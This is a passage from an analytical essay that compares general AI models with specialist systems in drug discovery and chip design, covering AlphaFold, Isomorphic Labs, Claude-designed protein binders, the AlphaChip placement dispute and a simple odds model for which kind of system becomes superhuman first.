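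Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, is more optimistic. He thinks AI could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases big pharma*.

A higher success rate would probably be worth more than faster design. Suppose each drug candidate costs $10 million to design and an average of $100 million to test. At a success rate of 8%, a company needs 12.5 candidates for each approved drug, which cost $1.375 billion in total. Free design would save $125 million of that, while doubling the success rate would save $688 million. But doubling the success rate requires a system that can predict what a molecule will do in a human body, which is much harder than predicting whether it will stick to a protein.

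### AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape by comparing its sequence with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, and the network combines many such clues. It was trained on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been filling for 50 years. As in weather forecasting, the most expensive input was data that the developers got for free. Measuring the structures again would cost $17 billion, at a common rough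 estimate of $100,000 each.

Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs inside Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021 to turn this work into medicines. A chemist can't tell from a protein's shape alone which molecule will bind to it. AlphaFold 3, which the two companies released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with small molecules, DNA and RNA. Isomorphic's own system, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which helps chemists decide which molecules to make, according to MoveTheNeedle.news.

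Isomorphic published test results for IsoDDE in February 2026. One test used a public benchmark that sorts pairs of proteins and molecules by how closely they resemble the examples AlphaFold 3 trained on. On the pairs least like those examples, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. For antibodies, it made 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as the free model Boltz-2. Isomorphic ran these tests itself, and outsiders can't repeat them because IsoDDE is private.

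The company has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds: $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. That would pay for about eight months of Anthropic's research compute at its spending rate in the first half of 2026. Alphabet, which owns Gemini, invested in both 2026 rounds, so it also has a large stake in a specialist.

### Chai Discovery, Boltz and Insilico

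Chai Discovery designs antibodies, the immune proteins that many modern drugs are modelled on. In 2025, it tested its Chai-2 system on 52 targets, with at most 20 designs for each. About 16% of the designs bound to their target, and half of the targets had at least one design that bound. Investors valued the company at $1.3 billion that December.

Boltz, which grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, releases its main models for free. Boltz-2 estimates how tightly a small molecule binds in about 20 seconds on one chip and comes close to the accuracy of physics simulations that take hours. Any company can use it, including one that builds its products on a general model.

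Insilico Medicine has come closer to showing that AI can produce a useful drug. It used AI both to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks that target. In a double-blind phase 2a trial in China, 71 patients took either a placebo or rentosertib on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks.

The trial, whose results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, mainly tested safety but also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres among the 17 on placebo (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6).

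That is encouraging, but the groups were small. By a rough calculation from those ranges, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the drug did nothing. Picking the best of three schedules makes a lucky result more likely. Some patients also stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Only a larger and longer trial can show whether rentosertib works.

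### Why specialists can make money without staying ahead

Patents reduce the financial risk to specialists from general models catching up. In the earlier example, a $50 million specialist started four times ahead of general models, but they improved fourfold a year, so its income stopped after 12 months and it lost $20 million. If it had also found one promising molecule in that time and sold the patent for $60 million, it would have made a $40 million profit.

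A patent lasts 20 years from filing. On the table's timings, a company that files after four years, once it has its molecule, would have 12 years of protected sales after approval. A rival with a better AI system couldn't sell the same molecule during that time, but it could design a different one for the same target.

Specialists can also earn money long before approval. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic $82.5 million up front, plus up to $2.9 billion if its drugs met milestones. By May 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) also listed Johnson & Johnson as a partner. Merck signed a research deal two days after the November round. These payments depend on whether the molecules are good, so Isomorphic can earn them regardless of what general models can do.

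### What slow feedback does to a large budget

Isomorphic had reportedly put no drug into human trials by early December 2026, five years after its founding. In its November announcement, the company mentioned "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immune diseases but gave no figures. Hassabis said the money would help move its first programmes towards trials.

More money buys more experiments but doesn't make each one finish sooner. A company with ten times the budget can test ten times as many molecules in parallel, which helps at the design stage. But it still has to wait two years to learn whether patients are healthier after two years.

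The results are also scarce. US regulators approve roughly 50 new drugs a year, so 40 years at that rate would provide only 2,000 successes, whereas AlphaFold 2 learned from 170,000 structures. On the cost figures above, Isomorphic's $7.7 billion would pay for five or six approved drugs, or 11 if AI doubled the success rate. That could be an excellent investment, but a model can't learn much about the human body from 11 successes.

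Slow feedback protects specialists from a frontier lab's larger budget, but it also keeps them from getting far ahead at anything that depends on trial results. In November 2025, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Tech Brew that the first wave of AI-designed drugs was only just entering early trials and that it was "too early to call it" (*Anthropic's new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process*, 2025). A year later, that is still largely true.

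### How the general labs entered the field

Anthropic began by selling tools. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, traces its moves from Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025 to two acquisitions in 2026. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio in April, for more than $40 million per employee, and Mithril Medicine, which had one employee, in July. By September, it had set up its own biology laboratory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). OpenAI has bought Orchestra Bio, which makes a platform for coordinating drug programmes.

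Mithril shows how much work a general model can take over. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to manage contracts, data and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. In less than 18 months, he went from an idea to mouse tests of an antibody treatment for LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy, a rare childhood disease. The antibody reconnects muscle cells to the tissue supporting them.

凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) reports that mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died, compared with one on the highest dose. If that group also had eight mice, a survival difference at least this large in the drug's favour would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The grip strength result is more promising, but neither result shows that the treatment would work in children.

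Mithril's two programmes are now among Anthropic's first in-house drug projects. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is focusing on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, partly because the experience should help it build better tools for others. So Anthropic may not need these drugs to make much money. 龙 writes in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* that human trials could begin in late 2028 at the earliest. Approval would then come around the end of 2035, based on the table's timings.

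Anthropic has also worked with six other organisations, which it lists in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). 龙 describes results from several of them:

- BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 molecules in ten weeks. The best bound more than ten times as tightly as the starting version.
- Claude generated about 35,000 antibody designs for Divergence Labs in roughly a month. In early tests, three of them were better than an existing drug at removing an allergy-causing antibody from immune cells.
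- Enveda had Claude review 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. It found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed, and cut their work from more than 25 hours to less than three.

Enveda's comparison is the clearest because people had reviewed the same pages. BigHat already had AI and an automated laboratory, so it is hard to tell how much of its improvement came from Claude.

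### Claude's protein binders

The best evidence on design comes from a test in which two versions of Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound to their targets, and Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets.

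Claude received no scientific guidance after its first instructions. It chose where on each target the proteins should attach, used specialist programs to propose proteins and others to predict which would bind, and then improved the best candidates. When the models had 48 hours to work on many targets at once, 26.7% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs bound, as did 22.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic says 10% to 15% is typical.

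Claude did best against human competitors on a protein called RBX1. In an earlier contest, 3.7% of entries bound to it. 40% of Mythos Preview's designs did, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the contest winner. But none of the 90 designs from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 worked on a smooth bacterial protein that has little for a binder to hold onto. On TNFα, the inflammation protein that the drug Humira blocks, Opus 4.8 succeeded and Mythos Preview, generally the stronger model, failed.

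The specialist programs deserve much of the credit. Horsman (2026) argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude was running the models protein designers already use and had not suddenly learned protein physics. Anthropic had also given it about 30,000 tokens of instructions for running a design campaign.

*Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (Wilke, 2026) attributes the high success rate mainly to one of these models, ESMFold2. It came from Biohub, the research organisation that EvolutionaryScale had joined, and was so new that few designers were using it. Anthropic instructed Claude to score its designs with ESMFold2. Wilke is probably right that this gave Claude an advantage over earlier human teams. A fair test would give expert designers ESMFold2 and the same computing budget as Claude.

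Comparisons between systems are also unreliable because success depends heavily on the target. Claude's success rate ranged from 0% to 90% across its 15 targets. Chai reported a 68% success rate for its own small proteins, but on different targets, so this doesn't show that Chai-2 is twice as good as Claude.

Cost is less of a problem, because a small company could afford both the computing for the specialist models and the laboratory tests. Each run covering many targets could use up to 12,500 hours on H100 chips for the specialist models. At the $1.95 an hour Anthropic paid in 2024, that comes to about $24,000, excluding Claude's own computing. Horsman estimates that laboratory tests probably cost at least another $100,000.

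### Overtaking specialists or buying their skills

So far, general labs are mostly buying specialist skills and using specialist models. Adaptyv Bio describes a division of labour in which general models plan the work, specialist models predict and design proteins, and automated laboratories test the results. Claude's binders fit that description well, and Claude may be the first AI to outperform experts at running an entire design campaign.

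To overtake the specialists at their own task, a general model would have to predict structures or binding better than IsoDDE, without help from a specialist program. No published test shows a general model doing this. A lab may have little reason to try, since it can use free specialist models or train its own.

General models come closer to replacing specialist tools in routine chemistry. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 raw instrument files from a laboratory that had made and analysed a compound. Claude worked out an undocumented file format and measured the compound's purity as 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. It finished within 25 minutes, while the laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement. Claude was faster, but matching the laboratory's result on one routine sample does not show superhuman accuracy.

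Claude could take business from specialists even if it never predicts protein structures itself. A drug company that can combine Claude with free tools such as ESMFold2 may see little reason to pay for a slightly better private system. Novo Nordisk has already adopted Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*). Ellis-Taitt thinks smaller specialists have only a short time to show that they offer something the labs can't build or buy. Those that own drug candidates or private laboratory data are probably safer than those that only sell software.

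Companies selling general models also have to guard against misuse, which is less of a problem for a company with a few known customers. Anthropic blocked protein design in Claude Fable 5, its model for general sale, because someone could use the same skills to design a weapon. It later introduced a programme that gives trusted organisations fewer restrictions. Having to check customers makes it more expensive to enter the field and harder to sell one unrestricted model to everyone.

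A larger purchase could change the balance. Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a frontier lab to buy a whole drug company in 2027. The lab would gain decades of private data, including records of failed drugs, that it can't get from published papers. Any resulting system might be superhuman partly because of what the drug company had already learned.

### Superhuman predictions and superhuman drug development

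AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, but this is only one part of one stage in the table. Anthropic points out that a tight binder is only the first step even for standard types of drug, and that minibinders are not a standard type. A drug also has to reach the right part of the body, stay there long enough and do little harm. Even a molecule that does all this won't help the patient if the company picked the wrong target.

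The early trial record fits this distinction. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024 that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works in patients, about 40% succeeded, roughly the industry average. The phase 2 figure came from only about ten drugs, so it could easily change.

A reasonable test of superhuman drug development is whether an AI-led programme gets a larger share of its candidates approved than the best human-led companies do. If the human rate is 8% and the AI's true rate is 16%, the AI programme would need to take about 110 candidates through trials to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. At $110 million each, that would cost $12 billion and take most of a decade, even if every trial started at once.

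An AI could therefore become superhuman at choosing drugs years before anyone could prove it. Unusually strong phase 2 results across many diseases would be good early evidence. If Isomorphic's first drugs enter trials before late 2028, it is likely to have such results before Anthropic does.

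## Chip design: a field where both kinds of system compete

Chip designers get feedback much faster than drug developers, but their quickest measures can be poor predictors of how well the finished chip will work. General models have done best at writing the code that describes a chip, while specialist software still does most of the layout.

### From a specification to a layout

A large chip has billions of transistors, so engineers describe what its circuits should do in code, and software works out the individual parts.

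| Step | What happens | How engineers judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Architects decide what the chip should do and how much power and space it can use | Mostly judgement, since customers' reactions come years later |
| Hardware code | Engineers describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog | Tests show whether a circuit works, but not whether the design is a sensible one |
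| Checking | Engineers simulate the circuits and prove some of them correct | Each test passes or fails, but engineers must judge whether they have tested enough |
| Placing and wiring | Software converts the code into parts and connections, which engineers and more software then arrange and wire | Numbers for speed, power, area and wire length, with judgement about trade-offs |

Checking is hard because even a simple circuit has too many possible inputs to test them all. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, and a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. Engineers therefore test a sample and use mathematical proof where they can. A mistake they miss is expensive because nobody can rewire a finished chip.

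### How AlphaChip learned to place blocks

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known specialist system for placement. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, explain that engineers could spend months on a layout, waiting up to 72 hours for software to evaluate each attempt. AlphaChip learns from a score that a computer can work out much faster:

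score = −(wire length + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, and density measures how tightly the parts are packed. AlphaChip places the large components, mostly memories, on a grid one at a time. Another program then adds the small logic gates in groups. AlphaChip receives its score only after this step and uses it to improve its choices in the next attempt.

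Before its main test, AlphaChip trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks, which are self-contained sections of a chip. It then spent up to six hours on each new block. The training plus one new block took about 1,060 hours of graphics-processor time. Even at the $1.95 an hour that Anthropic paid for much faster chips in 2024, that would cost about $2,100.

The paper said AlphaChip's layouts were "superior or comparable" to human ones on all key measures. It compared them on five blocks of a Google TPU. AlphaChip's worst timing violation, meaning how late the slowest signal arrives, was smaller on all five. Its layouts used less power on three blocks and had shorter wires on three, but the total delay of all late signals was lower than in the engineers' layouts on only two. These results justify "comparable", but five blocks with mixed scores are weak evidence for "superhuman", the word Google later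 used.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

A group inside Google argued in 2022 that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Early on, it also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reached a similar conclusion in 2023. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated and published an addendum in 2024 without correcting the results. Google called the layouts superhuman in an announcement the same month as the addendum. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the critics then renewed their objections.

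AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that the San Diego team had skipped the practice stage, which was like judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. The paper also says the team used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early, and tested on designs for older manufacturing technology.

They also pointed out that Google sent 10 AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. The Decoder reports that the wires were 3.2% shorter than in human layouts in the first of these generations and 6.2% shorter in the third. In a blind test at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties.

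The San Diego team dealt with most of the objections in a late 2025 revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). They started from a version of AlphaChip that Google had already trained on 20 TPU blocks. They used about ten times as many processes to collect training data as before, doubled the recommended training and added designs for 7-nanometre technology. They tested three designs in three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, though AlphaChip had the smaller total delay in most of them.

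The table shows results for one of the larger designs, a four-core processor in 7-nanometre technology. CMP is a commercial placement program from the design-software company Cadence.

| Method | Wire length | Total delay of late signals | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, already trained by Google | 8.9 metres | 1,449 nanoseconds | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 metres | 425 nanoseconds | 10 hours |
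| Human experts | 6.5 metres | 357 nanoseconds | under 12 hours |
| Cadence's CMP | 6.1 metres | 240 nanoseconds | 39 minutes |

At the cloud prices the researchers quote, the AlphaChip run cost about $1,900 and the simulated annealing run about $31.

Goldie and her co-authors had objected to comparisons with newer commercial software, because it might use ideas copied from AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues also tried the 2019 version of CMP, which came out before AlphaChip's first paper. On a smaller 7-nanometre design, it produced wires 13% shorter than AlphaChip's. However, the tests may favour CMP, because Cadence's software prepared every circuit using CMP's layout and did the final wiring.

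The score AlphaChip is trained to improve may be part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues measured how well the score's ranking of 30 good layouts of one design agreed with the final results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The agreement was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 for the worst timing violation. A system can therefore improve its score a lot without making the chip any faster.

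Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, say many learned systems fail to match experts because of the same weakness. Engineers avoid awkward gaps between components, for instance, but struggle to express that preference as a number. The researchers instead trained a system to infer a score from 50 expert-assisted layouts of one design. It did about as well as the experts on that design, but its scores were less reliable on designs that looked very different.

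Nearly everyone in the dispute has an interest in the outcome. Igor Markov, a leading critic, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Kahng helped write one of the older programs that AlphaChip's creators claimed it beat, and two of those creators now run a chip-design company. The San Diego results are stronger evidence because other researchers can repeat the tests, whereas Google's blind test and most of its TPU designs are private. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a reproduction of the original claims.

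AlphaChip may still work well at Google, which trains it on earlier TPU blocks that resemble the new ones. Google also has a strong financial reason not to use bad layouts in its chips. But if Google counts only the blocks where it chose AlphaChip's layout, the average savings in wire length will overstate AlphaChip's typical performance. I think AlphaChip is a useful specialist system, but its superhuman performance is unproven.

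### Synopsys, Cadence and the start-ups

Most large chipmakers use design software from Synopsys or Cadence, and both companies sell specialist AI that works with it. Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus choose settings for the design programs, run them, and use the speed, power and area the programs report to choose better settings. These measurements should be a better guide than AlphaChip's quick score. Synopsys said in early 2023 that customers had used DSO.ai for 100 commercial chips.

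According to Goldie and her co-authors, it is hard to tell how good these products are because standard licences prohibit customers from publishing comparisons. Cadence and Synopsys have relaxed some of their rules for researchers since 2022, which allowed Cheng and colleagues to publish the scripts for their tests.

The start-ups in this field are small by the standards of AI drug discovery:

- Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, raised its $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised it. CIOL, a technology news site, puts its total funding at $335 million and notes that it had no commercial chip on the market at the time.
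- Vinci, which simulates heat and other physics in chips, raised $250 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, as Dina (2026), in *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation*, reports.
- ChipAgents, which builds AI agents to design and check chips, has raised about $134 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*.
- Architect Labs raised $24 million for AI that designs and checks custom chips (Dina (2026), in *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*).

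These amounts total $743 million, about a thirtieth of what investors reportedly put into AI drug discovery in 2026. They would pay for roughly 23 days of Anthropic's research compute at its spending rate for the first half of the year. The comparison leaves out Synopsys, Cadence and the chipmakers' own teams, which probably spend much more.

Ricursive Intelligence's main published result, *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, is about a language model rather than chips. The company trained the model from scratch for $32 million, including experiments. It scored 80.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a general test of coding agents, slightly ahead of a much larger American open-weight model's 80.1. A private version runs Ricursive's chip-design platform, but the company gives no chip-design scores for either version.

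The founders of the leading specialist in placement evidently decided that they also needed a general model that writes code, and they spent about a tenth of the money they had raised on it. One coding test doesn't show that Ripple is as good as Claude or GPT. But if a $32 million model is good enough for chip work, a specialist company doesn't need to match a frontier lab's research budget. Ripple is also small enough to run on local hardware, which could appeal to chipmakers that don't want to send their designs to another company.

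### AlphaEvolve and Google's circuits

General models have entered chip design mainly through coding. Google DeepMind's white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that combines language models with evolutionary search. A user supplies a working program and a way to score it. Gemini models propose changes, the system scores each new version, and the best ones become starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve counts toward the general side because its new ideas come mostly from Gemini, a general model.

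In 2025, AlphaEvolve proposed a change to Verilog code that removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in neural networks. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had put the change into an upcoming TPU, and that any such proposal must pass checks that the circuit still works. AlphaEvolve improved on code that Google's engineers had already optimised heavily, but according to the white paper, conventional software found the same saving at a later step in the design process. The engineers could therefore have achieved it with their usual tools.

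Google now regularly uses the system to design the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the system found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data), a task that had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of its circuit designs as counterintuitive but efficient enough to go into the chip. Google did not say how much faster or smaller the system made the chip, or how many of its proposals had failed.

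AI agents can also improve the placement software itself. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) describes agents that rewrite an open-source program for placing and wiring circuits on FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. On five test designs, the rewritten program reduced the delay on the slowest path by up to 9.8% and the wire length by up to 18.1%, but the combined score improved by at most 2.7%. The delay was up to 6.0% lower than with software that tuned the original program's settings, even though the tuning software had more attempts.

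### Tests of hardware code

In 2023, small specialist models looked competitive at writing Verilog, a language used to design chips. One of them, RTLCoder, outperformed GPT-3.5, the general model behind the first version of ChatGPT. As in mathematics, the specialist's lead was brief. In a 2024 test by Nvidia researchers, the general model GPT-4o passed 63% of the tasks, while RTLCoder passed 34%.

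That test, VerilogEval, has 156 small design tasks. A model reads a description in English and writes the code, and a simulator checks whether the circuit gives the right outputs. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) combines these tasks with 46 from another benchmark, RTLLM, to test Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Each model gets one attempt per task and sees no examples. The tasks include counters, arithmetic circuits and controllers that move between a few fixed states. Seven of the 202 reference solutions fail simulation, conversion into a circuit, or both, so small differences between high scores mean little.

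General models have scored lower on harder tests. In 2025, Nvidia researchers published 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers, which included debugging and checking code as well as writing it. The best general models of the time solved no more than 34% of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. Models have improved a lot at programming since then, so this figure is best read as a minimum for what they can do in late 2026.

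Memorisation can also inflate scores on public benchmarks. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) takes its designs from open-source sites such as GitHub, where general labs also collect training data, so a model may have seen a design before being tested on it. None of these scores shows how many tasks an expert would complete in the same time with the same software, so even 100% would not prove that a model was superhuman.

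Passing such a test is also only a small part of the job. A model might write a correct counter but not notice that the counter will cause trouble when the rest of the chip enters a low-power state. Researchers now give agents access to the design tools and let them work through several steps. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026) describes this as a shift from generation to orchestration. General models are therefore following the same path as in drug discovery, where Claude runs specialist programs instead of replacing them.

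### Who pays for better chip design

Advanced chips are so expensive to design that there is strong demand for better tools. A widely quoted estimate from the consultancy International Business Strategies is about $540 million for a 5-nanometre chip. Releasing a chip sooner can be worth even more than designing it for less. If a new chip earns $1.2 billion a year until a rival replaces it, releasing it a month earlier is worth $100 million. Cheaper design would also justify building more of the specialised processors that Thompson and Spanuth studied.

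But the market for chip-design AI has few customers. Suppose ten chipmakers each gain $100 million a year from an AI system and pay a tenth of that for it. The seller would earn $100 million a year, a very good return for a company that had raised $24 million. For Anthropic, the same amount would be about 0.15% of revenue at the third-quarter rate, probably too little to draw its best people away from coding.

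Labs also want better chips because they buy computing. If a lab spends $40 billion a year on computing and better chips do the same work for 1% less, the lab saves $400 million a year, four times what it would earn from the ten chipmakers. This gives AI for chip design the same appeal to labs as AI that speeds up AI research. Google gains most directly because it designs its own chips, which helps explain why it built both AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve.

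Secret data gives established companies some protection. Software developers have put huge amounts of code online, but chipmakers rarely publish their best designs. A general lab can train a model on public Verilog examples without seeing how engineers fixed the timing problems in a leading processor. A specialist start-up has the same difficulty unless a chipmaker agrees to share its designs. Chipmakers can give their data to whichever supplier works best, or use it to train their own system.

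Chipmakers have little reason to favour either kind of system, because they gain from a better layout whoever supplies it. Nvidia's venture arm, for example, invested in Ricursive, although general labs are among Nvidia's biggest customers. Chipmakers can also combine the two, using a general model for the code and Cadence's software for the layout.

### Which kind of system leads at each step

People still lead at specification. A general model can summarise customers' requests or compare options, but architects have no quick way to score its advice. They also have few examples to learn from, since a company may release a major new design only every year or two.

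General models lead other AI systems at writing hardware code. GPT-4o was already well ahead of RTLCoder in 2024, and Ricursive's decision to train a general coding model is further evidence of this. General models are also faster than people at small circuits. But the fair comparison is with an expert who has simulators and, in 2026, probably a general model too, and nobody has shown that a general model alone does better than that expert.

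The competition is more open in checking chip designs. Specialist software can prove facts about small circuits that no engineer could check by hand, but someone has to decide which facts matter and break large problems into smaller ones. General models seem well suited to this work because they have become very good at proving theorems, and a claim about a circuit is a kind of theorem. Specialists such as Harmonic are also entering this area. I expect general models to lead here within a few years, provided engineers can state clearly what the chip is supposed to do.

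Specialist software leads at placing and wiring. In the San Diego tests, CMP produced shorter wires than the human experts in all nine cases, but the experts had the smaller total delay in seven of them. CMP could be called superhuman at placement only if wire length were all that mattered. The experts also spent less than 12 hours on each design, while engineers at a chipmaker might spend weeks. Those engineers use programs like CMP, so a fair test would give them the software and enough time to improve its layouts. On the current evidence, neither AlphaChip nor CMP has clearly passed that test, and no general model has beaten them at placement without using specialist software.

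## Combining the findings into a forecast

The answer varies so much by field that a forecast has to start with one field and one task. Anyone can repeat the following procedure:

1. State the task, the experts to beat, and the year of the tools they use.
2. Record five things: whether good data exist, how fast and clear the feedback is, how much general training transfers, whether a specialist costs less to build than a general model costs to adapt, and who would pay.
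3. Estimate each side's chance of reaching the mark in a typical year.
4. Convert the two chances into odds.
5. Ask somebody else to do the same, and compare the results.

The last step matters because one person's estimate leaves out about half of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts about AI from 339 experts. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

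### Five fields compared

| Field | Data | Feedback | Transfer from general training | Cheaper route | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Excellent and free | Clear, within days; slow for rare events | Probably little | Specialist | Public agencies, Google, energy companies |
| Drug discovery | Good for protein structures; scarce or private for trials | Weeks for binding, years for patients | Useful for planning and analysis; unproven for predicting binding | Unclear, and expensive either way | Investors and drug companies hoping for patents |
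| Chip design | Public for small circuits, secret for the best chips | Fast, but quick scores can mislead | Strong for hardware code, weak for layout | General for code, specialist for layout | Chipmakers, and labs that want cheaper computing |
| Mathematics | Published proofs and almost unlimited practice | Fast and clear once a proof is in formal language | Strong | General, once other customers have paid for the model | Few customers; labs do it partly for prestige |
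| Software | Huge amounts of public code | Fast for tests, slower for whether the design is good | Strong | General | Programmers, businesses and the labs themselves |

Specialist systems are more likely to reach superhuman levels first in weather forecasting, and general models are more likely to do so in mathematics and software. In drug discovery, slow feedback holds back both kinds of system. Chip design needs a separate forecast for each step.

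Software is the only field here without its own section, but the evidence for general models is strong. Genewein and colleagues report that AI recently translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In another case they cite, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. Programmers are also the labs' best customers, so labs train their general models directly for software work.

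Transfer is the hardest column to fill in. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could reason about real experiments using images and text. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, while the four science models averaged 25.0%, with a best score of 29.0%. That suggests broad training helps with scientific reasoning, but the averages don't adjust for budget. The specialists were also language models, so the result has little bearing on systems like AlphaFold or GraphCast.

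*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a general model that predicts text as well as possible across a mixture of tasks also matches every specialist on each task. In principle, then, breadth doesn't reduce performance. But real models have limited capacity, which is the basis of Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialists, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens in practice.

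### From judgements to odds

Suppose general models have a constant yearly chance g of reaching the mark, and specialists have a constant yearly chance s. In any short period, the chance that somebody reaches it is proportional to g + s, and the general models' part of that is g. So

probability that a general model is first = g / (g + s)

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, used the same assumption to model firms racing to make an invention. Here are three invented fields:

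| Field | g | s | General model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% |
| First in any of the three | 0.32 | 0.7 | 31% |

The last row adds up the chances in each column. The general model is at least as likely as the specialist to reach superhuman level first in two of the three fields. But it has only a 31% chance of being the first system to do so in any of them, because the specialist in field A will probably get there before any other system reaches that level in any field. Field A roughly resembles weather forecasting before GraphCast.

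The formula treats g and s as continuous rates, which makes it slightly inaccurate when a yearly chance is large. Converting the yearly chances exactly changes the 4% to 3% and the 31% to 28%. Most people's guesses about g and s will be off by far more than that.

A waiting time may be easier to estimate than a yearly chance. If a general model has an even chance of reaching the mark within seven years, g is about 0.1 (0.69 divided by 7). Each side's estimate should ignore the other side's progress.

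In drug development, the mark could be getting a larger share of candidates approved than the best human-led companies do. A cautious forecaster might put g between 0.03 and 0.06, and s between 0.05 and 0.1. The general model's chance of reaching the mark first then ranges from 23% to 55%. With both rates at the middle of their ranges, that chance is 38%, and there is a 30% chance that neither side reaches the mark within ten years. These rates are guesses, and a small disagreement about them can change which side is more likely to get there first.

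### When the chances aren't constant

Doraszelski (2003) points out that in models of this kind, a firm's past research doesn't affect its present chances. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* similarly argues that such a contest isn't really a race, because no firm can pull ahead. When firms can pull ahead, a follower may give up even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. A specialist company whose investors see a general model catching up might also give up.

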